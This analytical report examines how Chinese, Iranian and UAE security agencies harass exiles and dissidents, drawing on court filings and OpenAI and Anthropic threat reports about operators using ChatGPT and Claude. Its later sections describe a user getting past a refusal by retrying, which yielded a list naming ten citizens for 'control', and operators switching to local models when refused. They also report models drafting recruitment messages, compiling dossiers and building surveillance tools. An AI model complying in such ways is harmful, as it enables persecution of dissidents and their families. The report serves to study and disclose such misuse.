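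The method resembles mass reporting, but uses one trusted employee instead of hundreds of false complaints. Language models could fabricate the evidence faster, but they could not replace Jin's position in the company. The Saudi government had gained a similar advantage from its recruit at Twitter. The charges against Jin and two others also include conspiring to use email and video-call accounts in victims' names without authority, so the scheme also involved access to private information.

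Other pressure took place offline. Prosecutors say the 912 group targeted activists' relatives in China and that one dissident's father was put under house arrest. In a third case, they allege that the ministry asked Lu Jianwang, a New York resident, in March 2022 to confirm where a pro-democracy dissident lived. Lu was one of two men arrested in April 2023 over an alleged Chinese police station in Manhattan. An agent can search public records for an address, but the ministry allegedly wanted someone nearby to check it, and house arrest requires police officers.

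### How investigators tied accounts to officers

Platforms can see that two accounts behave alike or share a connection, but this seldom shows who is typing. The 912 complaint names individual officers and includes photographs of most of them. Ja Ian Chong, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Bloomberg that the case stood out because it identified the officials who allegedly directed the work.

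Much of the published evidence was ordinary office paperwork. FBI agents quoted the group's internal records and communications, and investigators obtained its guide for new members and official ministry orders. The dates on the orders helped with attribution. After the May 2022 order about George Floyd, for example, an account that prosecutors attribute to the group posted about him many times. A single match like this would prove little, because many people posted about the anniversary of his death. It carries more weight alongside records showing that the group controlled the account.

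The affidavit also includes photographs of officers in the "duty room" and in a classroom, which software would not need. Members of the unit circulated a meme that paired armed soldiers ("how my grandfather fought for China") with a man in a T-shirt at a computer ("How I fought for China").

Working hours were probably less useful as evidence here than they were to the Uyghur activists, because the unit watched Guo on holidays and staffed its desks all night, leaving few obvious gaps in its activity.

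### Meta and Spamouflage

In August 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, linked a much larger network to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" (*Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, 2023). Researchers had followed parts of it for years as Spamouflage, a name that refers to its habit of hiding political messages among unrelated posts. Meta connected the activity as one operation for the first time. The operation had been active on more than 50 platforms and forums, from YouTube, TikTok and Reddit to dozens of small ones.

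Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign*. That is about sixteen times as many Facebook accounts as the 470 it removed in its 2017 action against the Internet Research Agency. The figures include only what Meta found on its own services.

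The 912 group may have been only one part of the larger Spamouflage operation, in which case its 34 defendants represent a fraction of the labour involved. Jack Stubbs of Graphika said in April 2023 that the group's activity closely resembled pro-Chinese operations his firm had seen, and both the group and Spamouflage have been attributed to Chinese police. But Meta's attribution of Spamouflage is less specific than a list of named officers. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook deletes thousands of accounts, citing Chinese troll army ‘covert operation’* quotes Meta's report as describing "geographically dispersed operators across China", who could not all have worked from one duty room in Beijing.

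In SecurityWeek's *Meta Fights Sprawling Chinese ‘Spamouflage’ Operation*, Ben Nimmo, who by then led Meta's threat intelligence work, called Spamouflage the largest known covert influence operation, "though unsuccessful". Its harassment should be judged separately. O’Sullivan, Devine and Gordon reviewed court documents and platform disclosures for CNN in *China is using the world’s largest known online disinformation operation* and found that attacks on US residents were often vile and deeply personal, and that some included threats of violence. Still, some of this work probably reached no one, not even its target, as with the account that abused the social media executive.

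The network kept operating after the charges and the removals. Fortune (2024) reported in September that Graphika had traced an account to Spamouflage that posed as an American voter called Harlan and had a profile picture that was probably AI-generated. By then operators could use AI to generate faces as well as translate text, and a user linked to the Chinese police later used ChatGPT to edit status reports on such operations.

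## Operations that a Chinese police-linked user described to ChatGPT

On 25 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the ChatGPT account of a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". These operations targeted critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad, and combined harassment with propaganda. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, compared the user's habit to keeping a diary.

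Outsiders learned about earlier operations from leaked files and FBI evidence. This time an operator passed the reports to a foreign company during ordinary office work. They are detailed, but they are one person's account, apparently written for managers, and staff have reason to exaggerate to their managers.

OpenAI summarised the status reports without publishing them, and did not explain how it connected the user to law enforcement. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that the evidence comes from a single account. OpenAI says it cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims, because checking some would require data that only the platforms hold and others concern events offline.

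### The claimed scale

In one draft the user claimed that 300 operators in their province were working on influence operations across Chinese and foreign platforms. That is almost nine times the number of officers US prosecutors charged in 2023. Other updates mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere in China. If each of mainland China's 31 provinces, regions and large cities had 300 operators, the total would exceed 9,000, but OpenAI reports no sizes for the other teams and estimates "at least hundreds" of operators nationwide.

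The 300 staff also worked on domestic operations. According to the user, the operations produced millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, but only tens of thousands on foreign ones. OpenAI does not say how the province divided its staff between domestic and foreign work, so the number who worked on critics abroad could be far below 300. But it could be higher than the post counts suggest, because a Chinese police officer takes longer to write a post in Japanese or English than in Chinese.

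The user said that thousands of accounts posted, many of them fake or directed by the operation, and that the operations ran on more than 300 foreign platforms. Meta had counted more than 50 platforms and forums in 2023. Tens of thousands of posts spread over 300 platforms average at most a few hundred each. Even a platform that gets few posts takes staff time, because someone has to register accounts there and learn how the site works.

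At different times the user referred to more than 100 tactics, under themes such as manipulating narratives, suppressing content, attacking critics' legitimacy, applying psychological pressure and exploiting platforms. Some were crude, such as flooding a conversation with irrelevant posts, while others required knowledge of the target, such as stoking quarrels within a dissident community. The number reflects how finely someone had divided the work and is weak evidence of how much of it took place. A written catalogue makes automation easier, because managers can more readily assign a task to new staff or software once they have named and described it.

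### Online and offline tasks

The table sorts the work that the user described by the stages of a campaign.

| Stage | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Monitoring and profiling critics | None mentioned |
| Preparing accounts and material | Fake accounts, a false obituary, forged court documents, a website of personal details | Hostile posters |
| Public attack | Mass posting, abusive replies, hacked livestreams | Posters in critics' home towns and near relatives' homes |
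| Mass reporting | Thousands of complaints, some with AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence | None mentioned |
| Private threats | Terrorist images sent by direct message | Possibly the warning from false US immigration officials |
| Pressure on family, employer or landlord | None described in detail | False accusations made to a suspect's employer or landlord |
| Reporting to superiors | Status reports edited with ChatGPT | None mentioned |

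Some tasks combined the two. The user said that in one case plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures online as if local people had made the posters. An image generator could produce a similar photograph without officers putting up a poster, but it would not place one where the relatives would see it, which was presumably part of the purpose.

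The impersonation of US immigration officials is harder to classify. The user said that Chinese operators had "disguised themselves" as officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. OpenAI does not say whether they did this in person, by telephone or in writing. A language model could write a warning letter, but a visit would require people in the country who were willing to commit a crime there. The user also quoted a security official on an attempt to use forged US county court documents to get a social media account taken down. The official said that the operators had not carried it through but that it showed potential.

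Most of the offline work took place inside China. For example, the user described how police arrested and interrogated a young woman whom they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Software can't do that work. The police can seldom do anything similar to a critic in Los Angeles or Milan, except through relatives in China. Desk work therefore makes up a larger share of a campaign against an exile, so agents could take over more of such a campaign than of one against someone in China.

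### Where the operators used AI

The user's updates mentioned using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, content creation and internal documentation. OpenAI concluded that the operators relied mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor their use. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. All three were released in January 2025 or earlier. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, though it had previously caught users from China who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media and writing phishing emails.

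OpenAI's summary does not describe an AI agent. Models seem to have handled separate tasks while people decided what to do next and carried the results from one task to the next. CyberScoop described most of OpenAI's February cases similarly, with AI amplifying existing operations in limited ways. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Lyngaas that the findings clearly demonstrate China's use of AI to enhance information operations. They do not show that AI replaced anyone. The user described hundreds of operators alongside systematic use of AI, but without an earlier headcount there is no way to tell whether the team had shrunk or grown.

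OpenAI could see only part of the AI use. The campaign posts that its investigators found did not appear to come from its models, and if operators wrote them with a local copy of Qwen, no company could have noticed. OpenAI learned of the paperwork because the user sent it to ChatGPT. If the user had edited it on a local model as well, OpenAI would have had nothing to report.

### Hui Bo and Jie Lijian

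Investigators tested the user's claims by looking for matching traces on public websites. Two cases show how far this method can go.

Hui Bo is a Chinese dissident with about 11,000 followers on X. The user said that operators had posted abusive replies to his tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about what he wrote, which led X to restrict his account. The user also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find an imitation.

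On 29 November 2025 OpenAI's investigators found a restriction notice on Hui's profile. A search for his name returned several accounts with his name and picture, but his real account was not among the top results. Some of the fakes listed an email address and a telephone number that his real profile did not. The user had also described fake accounts on Bluesky, a rival network, meant to take dissidents' names before they could move there. Investigators found five accounts there that appeared to impersonate Hui, all created on 5 December 2024, and smaller batches for two other critics.

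The copies are good evidence that somebody was impersonating Hui, and the Bluesky accounts' shared creation date suggests that one person or team made them. But OpenAI could not confirm whether or how anyone had sent the complaints, and X might have restricted the account for some other reason. Only X has the complaint records that could settle this.

The user said that operators had targeted Jie Lijian, another dissident, by making a false obituary and photographs of a gravestone and posting them in large numbers. OpenAI found an October 2023 report by Voice of America's Chinese service on rumours of Jie's death, which had spread that August with fake obituaries, gravestones and memorial photographs. OpenAI also found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", which was created in July 2023 and tweeted an obituary on 24 August. The date matches the period when the rumours spread,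 but OpenAI did not attribute the account to any particular operation.

Both matches rely on facts that were already public. Anyone could see the restriction on Hui's account, and Voice of America had reported the obituaries in Chinese, so an official trying to impress a superior might have claimed credit for someone else's work. The same objection applies to a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The user called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", the same words that form the logo of a site OpenAI had exposed in May 2024. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) describes how accounts in that network used its models to research social media activity, write posts and debug a website.

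Agents could probably combine writing replies, setting up lookalike profiles and producing false images with little help. These are all the tasks described in the two cases apart from the complaints. Someone still had to think of pretending that Jie was dead. Filing thousands of complaints is tedious for people, but if a platform ignored repeated complaints, they would be useless whether people or agents filed them.

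### The failed campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who was about to become prime minister and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. This was mainly an influence operation, since a few tweets were very unlikely to silence her. The episode is the best evidence that the user had inside knowledge of real operations.

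The draft plan called for operators to post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, attack her position on immigration, stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right sympathies, turn anger towards US tariffs, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia. It included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents.

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October the user returned with a status report to polish, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead. The campaign included five of the six elements, all but Inner Mongolia, and the user claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the operators probably used locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI's written account says only that they seem to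 have managed without ChatGPT. Either way, the refusal delayed them by about two weeks at most. The user already had an outline, and the campaign's problem was its lack of an audience.

The status report included a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found it in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, from late October. Accompanying memes accused Takaichi of far-right connections and complained about tariffs, as the plan had proposed. Many of the accounts were created within the same few days. An outsider could have read about the rumours of Jie's death in the news, but was unlikely to have come across a hashtag that almost nobody had seen.

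In November a second version of the hashtag appeared, with the same meaning in more idiomatic Japanese. One YouTube channel used both on the same video, which suggests that the same operators corrected their wording. They evidently wrote the first version without help from anyone who could write a natural Japanese slogan.

An X account also connected the operation to the harassment of exiles. On 19 November it posted five tweets with the original hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to a tweet in which Li Ying, a dissident who posts as "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", quoted a study by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The replies insulted Li and the group and accused them of spying. The user had described attacks on both to ChatGPT.

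Few people saw the campaign. By 28 November no version of the YouTube video had more than four views. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically drew no response, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. Investigators therefore probably missed some of the activity, but accounts removed that quickly had little time to gather followers.

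### Results that the user reported

In a separate update, the user recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) received more than 300 shares or comments. This low count is believable partly because it makes the unit look ineffective, although managers may have treated 300 as a target and been pleased with the posts that reached it. Some of the shares may also have come from the operation's own accounts.

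Such results are normal for covert networks. DiResta, who used to study them at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". DiResta cites data that Twitter released in 2022 on six networks, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. They had posted 705,864 tweets about the US midterm elections, and 84 per cent of these had no likes.

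Dividing the 50,000 posts by the 300 operators would not show how much each person produced, because the two figures come from different documents and OpenAI gives no period for either. The post count also covers only the user's unit, which may have been smaller than the provincial team, and leaves out posts on Chinese networks. The 300 can serve as a headcount in an estimate of labour costs, but the operators' daily output is unknown.

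The user also claimed that dissidents had lost followers, become less active or given up entirely, and that platforms had taken down some of their accounts. OpenAI urged readers not to take these claims lightly, given the physical and psychological harassment that the user described. It also noted that Hui Bo and Li Ying were still active on X on 30 November 2025. So was a pro-Taiwan account that operators claimed to have targeted with more than 50 fake accounts, hostile comments, terrorist images and false complaints.

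OpenAI names no one who gave up, so the three surviving accounts do not refute the claim that others did. An exile who closed her account two years ago would have been harder for investigators to find. But an operator can easily take credit when a critic goes quiet for private reasons. Shares and comments cannot show which happened.

### Contractors and the insults against Li Ying

Four months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The first probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. Most of its English-language output blamed data centres for rising American electricity bills, but the group also targeted critics in the diaspora.

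The operators asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li Ying and for short insults to post at his team's X account. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. OpenAI does not say whether the model also refused the request for information. The operators tried to harass other Chinese political commentators, including Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi. They tried a gentler approach with a former Chinese police officer who now lives in the United States and has a YouTube audience. They posed as immigrants, students and mothers and encouraged him to talk about the failures of American policy.

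The same accounts also used ChatGPT to get code that would automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, to extract usernames and format data for worksheets, and to edit work reports about building credible accounts. Software that logs in to many accounts and handles the replies saves far more hours than generating insults, which take a person seconds to write and which the operators could easily have got from another model. It also comes closer to an AI agent than anything in the February case, although OpenAI describes code written on request and gives no indication that a model was running the accounts.

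ChatGPT may also have refused requests inconsistently. Prompts from the second group suggested a connection to China's public security system, though OpenAI could not establish which institution the group's members worked for. One user called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform. The group generated large batches of short Chinese comments. OpenAI lists harassing dissidents among the purposes of these comments and does not mention a refusal. When the group asked for a system to automatically collect posts by "key persons", the model gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

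If provincial governments outsource the work, any savings from AI go first to the contractor, which may or may not lower its price. The Saudi government had a similar arrangement with the marketing company Smaat, but the February user described what seem to be government teams. OpenAI does not give the contractor's headcount or fees.

OpenAI found little or no engagement with most posts from either group, and rated the second group's activity Category One on the Breakout Scale. The company had an interest in the case because a related network on X was spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Part of the finding has since received some outside support. About three months later, X said it had identified roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, around 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta thinks some of these belonged to the network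 OpenAI had described. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed part of the activity and also found essentially no audience. Neither X nor Linvill is known to have examined the attempts to insult Li.

### Responses from China and from targets

China's government denied the February findings without discussing any particular claim. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not familiar with the matter and saw no basis for the accusation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). A day later she called the allegations completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). In June the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the second set of findings by telling Reuters that it was not familiar with the research but opposed "groundless attacks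 or smears against China", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026).

*Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a response on behalf of "Teacher Li", argues that the February findings confirm what dissidents abroad have experienced for years, and that the people responsible are not a "spontaneous online mob". The matching hashtag and the reused X account support the second point, at least for some of the abuse.

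The statement goes further than the evidence in two ways. It attributes the thousands of fake accounts and the 300 foreign platforms to the 300 operators in a single province, but OpenAI gives those totals for the operations as a whole. It also says that the Communist Party has used AI for this harassment for years, but some of the harassment the user described predates the AI models they named, and OpenAI does not mention any use of AI in the 2023 hoax about Jie's death.

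## Researching and approaching targets: security offices that used Claude

The police-linked user in OpenAI's February case mostly asked a model to edit reports on work that people had already done. Other security offices have used a model to do the work itself, mainly at the research stage of a campaign. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has a chapter on surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. Anthropic could see what these users asked Claude to do, which shows the work more directly than status reports written for a manager.

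Four of the cases involve Chinese and Iranian security offices or people working for them. Anthropic labels each group "GTG", for "Generative Threat Group", followed by a number. The table separates work that would otherwise take a specialist, routine work, and the decisions that people kept. The last column is partly inference, because Anthropic saw the instructions to Claude but seldom saw what officials did with the results.

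| Case | Skilled work Claude did | Routine work Claude did | Decisions people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-14020, religious affairs desk, China | Translation and analysis | Summaries, formatting, daily digests | Whom to study, whether to use the leverage found |
| GTG-14010, recruitment in Syria | Writing Syrian Arabic, assessing candidates | Turning chat messages into records | Whom to approach, what to offer |
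| GTG-14021, police and state security, China | Writing code, sorting people into enforcement categories | Collecting posts, daily briefings | Whether to summon or follow anyone |
| GTG-34007, security units, Iran | Software engineering, network analysis | Sifting tweets | Which tasks to set, what to do about each person |

### The religious affairs desk

In GTG-14020, one operator, probably at a desk that collected intelligence on religious affairs, used Claude to compile Chinese-language files on people across Asia. The subjects included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and people connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Some were private citizens, and one taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

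The operator supplied material in several languages from Chinese and foreign platforms. Claude translated and summarised it, then filled in the office's templates for "clue reports", drafts of personnel research and daily digests. Each file covered the subject's China-related activities, any scandals, and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", a Communist Party term for leverage officials can use against someone. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media accounts and the floor plans of religious buildings.

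The templates made this work easy to hand over, because telling analysts which headings to fill in had already removed much of the judgement from each file, as the catalogue of tactics did for the operators in OpenAI's case. People also set the political line. The operator told Claude to write from "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong an "evil cult".

Anthropic linked the accounts to the Chinese state by their targets, which matched the priorities of the state's religious affairs bodies, and by their templates and official vocabulary. One user also disclosed that they were an information security officer for the state.

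### The claim that many teams became one office

The claim that many teams of analysts became one office handling thousands of investigations a month comes from a list of trends at the start of Anthropic's chapter. The case description is more modest. It mentions one operator and four concurrent workstreams, and compares the result to the work of a team of analysts. It gives no earlier headcount, monthly total or source for the unit's former size. Axios and The Next Web repeated the claim without adding evidence.

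A user may have mentioned the reorganisation while working with Claude, in which case the claim comes from inside the office. Or the company's analysts may have estimated how many people the work would have taken without AI, and their estimate may have been misreported in the summary as an actual staffing change. Only a real reorganisation would show that a government had reduced the staff on a task because of AI, and even then it may have moved those staff to other work.

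The saving depends on how many people previously did the work, and that figure is missing. Switching to a single operator saved 75 per cent of the hours if each of the four workstreams had occupied one analyst, and 95 per cent if each had occupied a team of five.

The monthly output is also hard to reconcile with one operator. Two thousand investigations a month, about the fewest that "thousands" could mean, would leave a person who works 176 hours a month roughly five minutes for each, about as long as Marat Burkhard had to write a comment in St Petersburg. Nobody can check a dossier on a cardinal in five minutes. Perhaps most of the "investigations" were brief digests, or the office had more staff than the one operator the company describes. If neither is true, nobody checked most of the files, and part of the saving came from tolerating mistakes. If Claude confused someone with a namesake,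 that person's file could list the namesake's scandals.

### Recruitment in a language the operator did not know

The operator of GTG-14010 contacted people as well as researching them. The operation sought information on ethnic Uyghurs who had recently joined the new Syrian army, in formations that China designates as terrorist. The operator, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, looked for people in Syria who might have access to these units and tried to recruit them, including by offering money.

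This was espionage against armed groups, which many governments practise, rather than harassment of critics. But the same operator planned attacks on exiled Uyghur journalists. Harassment campaigns can also depend on a convincing approach to a stranger, as when someone posing as a journalist contacted the Iranian activist in Germany.

Separate software extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms and profiled people whose money troubles, separation from family or disillusionment might make them receptive. It then scored the candidates and drafted messages in Syrian dialect. During conversations that lasted several days, it translated the replies and advised the operator on next steps. On the operator's instructions, it played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who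 checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. Finally, it formatted the results for what Anthropic suspects was a handover to a case officer.

Without Claude, the operator would have needed at least a translator who wrote natural Syrian Arabic and probably an analyst to sort the messages, which is only a few salaries. The main gain was that someone who didn't know the language could attempt the job at all, and a count of hours saved would leave that out.

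The operator could not judge the Arabic, and the "expert" that checked it was the same model that had written it. Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to become an informant, so there is no evidence of how the messages read to Syrians.

The operator also looked for targets with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of China. Software can find these relatives, but only China's domestic security agencies can pressure them. Dirks and colleagues call such pressure "coercion-by-proxy". The operator may not have belonged to those agencies. The company judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor working for state security, and found that the operator had drafted bids and brochures to sell surveillance platforms to government bureaus.

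### Ten people named for "control"

GTG-14021 covers three operations by people connected with local police and state security in China. All three served "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. They ranged from one person working by hand to an automated routine inside a bureau.

A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands and programs on a user's computer, to extract material through a browser, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The operation's monitoring list included the account of Li Ying, or "Teacher Li". This use of Claude is closer to an AI agent than anything OpenAI described in February, because the model carried out a chain of steps with tools. People still decided which sources to watch and who would receive the reports.

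In another operation, a user at a police academy obtained a report naming ten private citizens as targets for what the security services call "control". The report sorted them by the measure to be used, such as stopping them before they could petition the authorities, summoning them for a "talk" (in practice, coercive questioning) or monitoring their movements and communications. This is the chapter's clearest case of a model making part of a judgement that an officer would normally make.

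The report's practical importance is less clear. Anthropic calls the user a police academy student in one passage and a police academic in another. A student might have written about real people for an exercise. The company does not say that any officer received the list or acted on it.

In the third operation, a local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. Its staff wrote a manual for the method, including a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst. They also asked Claude for the assembly point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of Uyghur cultural venues in Turkey and screenings organised by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. These requests probably saved little labour, since organisers of a public march usually announce its route. They are alarming because somebody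 might act on the answers, but doing so would require people in Vancouver or Turkey.

### The Iranian units

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two connected units that it links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary domestic security forces. One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across the provinces. It claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year.

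That number is the organisation's own, and the company does not attribute it to Claude. Staff may have compiled many of the files by hand, in which case the number shows what a large human workforce can do. It comes to about 530 people a month. The Chinese desk's "thousands" would be at least three times as many from a single office, so the two organisations were probably counting different things.

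The unit's use of Claude is better documented. It used Claude to run a network analysis of 155,216 tweets that named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At ten seconds a tweet, one person would need about eleven working weeks to read them all. But older software could already map who replies to whom without anyone reading the tweets, so Claude saved less labour than that compared with earlier methods.

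The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude in place of software engineers. Its main product was a Firefox extension that was disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times and collected the identities of social media users in bulk. The unit also built a tool for linking telephone numbers to people and a bot for mass reporting on Telegram. Engineers are expensive, but a unit needs them mainly while building and repairing its tools. Once a tool works, operators can use it without engineers or Claude, so banning the unit's Claude accounts may not stop them.

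Both units fed information into a shared case-management system called Arman. Each person's file had fields for a national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labelled "action". The company found signs that the units were carrying out tasks set by senior officials. Nothing in its account suggests that Claude decided what went under "action".

### Plans without a known attack

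Research on a target does not become harassment until an official acts on it or the target learns of it. Most of the activity in these cases had not visibly reached that point.

The most detailed plan for harassment came from the operator in the Syrian case. It combined mass reporting, bot amplification and efforts to portray journalists from the Uyghur diaspora, notably at the Uyghur Post, as fronts for foreign interests. The Ecuadorian newspaper El Telégrafo had made a similar accusation against Martha Roldós. Anthropic describes the operator's campaign only as a plan.

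Several other preparations also have no known victim:

- The company names nobody whose Telegram account the Iranian bot attacked.
- It reports no operation at the march in Vancouver or the other events that the Chinese bureau researched.
- In a separate case, it linked a commercial surveillance company to a stock of more than 255 synthetic social media accounts. It found no evidence that anyone had used them against real people before it banned the account behind them.

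Two activities did reach real people. The operator in the Syrian case talked with potential recruits, and a member of the Qom unit used the extension to harvest identities.

Anthropic would rarely know if police visited a target's relatives, so its silence does not show that no visits took place. Such visits do happen. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* cites interviews by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists with 105 targeted Chinese exiles in 23 countries. Half said that the authorities had interrogated or intimidated their relatives in China, often within hours of a protest abroad. To react that quickly, police must identify protesters fast, which software can help with, and have officers near the family's home. But nobody has linked a particular visit to a file that Claude produced.

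### Where refusals worked and where they failed

Claude refused some requests in three of the four cases. In the Syrian case, it declined several requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale, but drafted the recruitment messages and helped plan the campaign against the journalists. In the Iranian case, it refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but fulfilled many requests to build surveillance software. Software requests are harder to judge because a marketing firm or an academic could also use code that collects public profiles.

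At the police academy, Claude at first refused to produce a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but the user tried again and obtained the guidance that named the ten citizens. In another of the three Chinese security operations, the model complied over many sessions without intervention. Anthropic mentions no refusal in the religious affairs case, where the tasks looked most like ordinary office research. It acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and says it is using the findings to train its models and build new safeguards.

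A refusal that a user can overcome by asking again delays the office by a few minutes. A human analyst who objected to such a list could have resigned or leaked it, as staff at the Internet Research Agency leaked their documents. But because the office used Claude, a company outside the state's control could see the requests.

### The Citizen Lab proposals and Klein's assessment

In an October 2026 commentary, Pundyk and colleagues at the Citizen Lab conclude from these cases that AI replaces some specialists and can also assemble the scattered traces that diaspora communities leave online into reports on people's relationships, politics, whereabouts and weaknesses. Once an office has built a model into a fixed routine, a few staff can supervise repeated surveillance. The office can use the results for physical surveillance, coercion, recruiting informants and disrupting activists' work,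 although the researchers note that the cases do not show that any reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

A probable government contractor in China had an automated system that followed a fixed routine to process between 15 and 30 or more foreign news articles a day. One or two analysts could read and summarise that many, so the system is limited evidence of a labour saving. It gave the contractor a cheap daily briefing but did not replace a large department.

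The researchers want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a separate category of threat from domestic surveillance and influence operations. The Chinese cases suggest that some activity will be hard to classify, since local security offices watched petitioners at home and exiles abroad as part of the same mission. A separate category would still make it easier to count cases against exiles, which companies now report in different ways.

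According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, the commentary then makes proposals in three areas:

- **Disclosure and notification.** The researchers praise the detail that Anthropic published and argue that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may face similar operations, but that there is no standardised reporting by which to assess them. They also want companies to warn affected communities in languages and formats that people can understand. Google and Apple already notify users whom state-backed attackers target. An AI company has a harder task, because the target of a dossier may never have used its product.
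- **Detection and refusal.** They recommend looking for a combination of social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of weaknesses and inference of political views, and not relying on obvious keywords. The Syrian operation combined at least the first three. The method would probably work less well against the Qom unit, which asked for software and could do the profiling elsewhere.
- **Evidence.** They want companies to keep detailed records of incidents, including data on who was responsible, for later lawsuits and criminal investigations. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese edition of the same digest, adds that what a company should preserve depends on local law and remains contested.

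The digest's editors had found no public response from any of the four companies by 8 November.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He said individual employees or contractors can now automate work that once took teams. The operations support his point about targets, since nearly all of them pursued communities that the same governments had watched for years.

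The same people might not have had files without AI. An office has reason to concentrate on prominent people when each dossier takes an analyst several days, but if a dossier takes minutes, it can add a college instructor or an ordinary churchgoer with little extra work. The chapter contains no earlier list of targets for comparison, so it cannot show how often this happens.

Klein also said that some users move to open-source models when safeguards or bans cause them too much trouble. OpenAI believed that the Chinese operators in its February case already relied on such models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a national interception platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account but could not disable the platform, which ran on local models. Staff at the Chinese state security bureau have also lost their accounts, but they presumably still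 have their manual and could follow most of it with a different model.

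## Running fake accounts with AI, 2025 to 2026

Chinese and Iranian security offices used Claude mainly to research people. Other groups have used AI for the next two stages, preparing fake accounts and posting from them. Those stages previously employed hundreds of people in St Petersburg and Riyadh. In 2014 a writer on the Internet Research Agency's English-language project managed sixteen accounts. In 2026 investigators described operations in which a single person or company controlled hundreds or thousands of accounts.

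These totals can be misleading because accounts do very different work. An account that only adds views to a politician's posts needs almost no attention, but an operator who uses a fake account to argue with an exile has to read her replies and remember what the persona told her last week.

### One actor linked to the UAE

In a case that Anthropic calls GTG-84002, a single actor used Claude to run a covert campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has banned. The company links the campaign with high confidence to UAE government officials. The actor built and managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, which made up one of five lines of work. The actor also:

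- created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and published human rights reports in its name
- wrote testimony on Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the UAE
- researched 18 members of the European Parliament and several prominent journalists, and built personal files on them
- compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan

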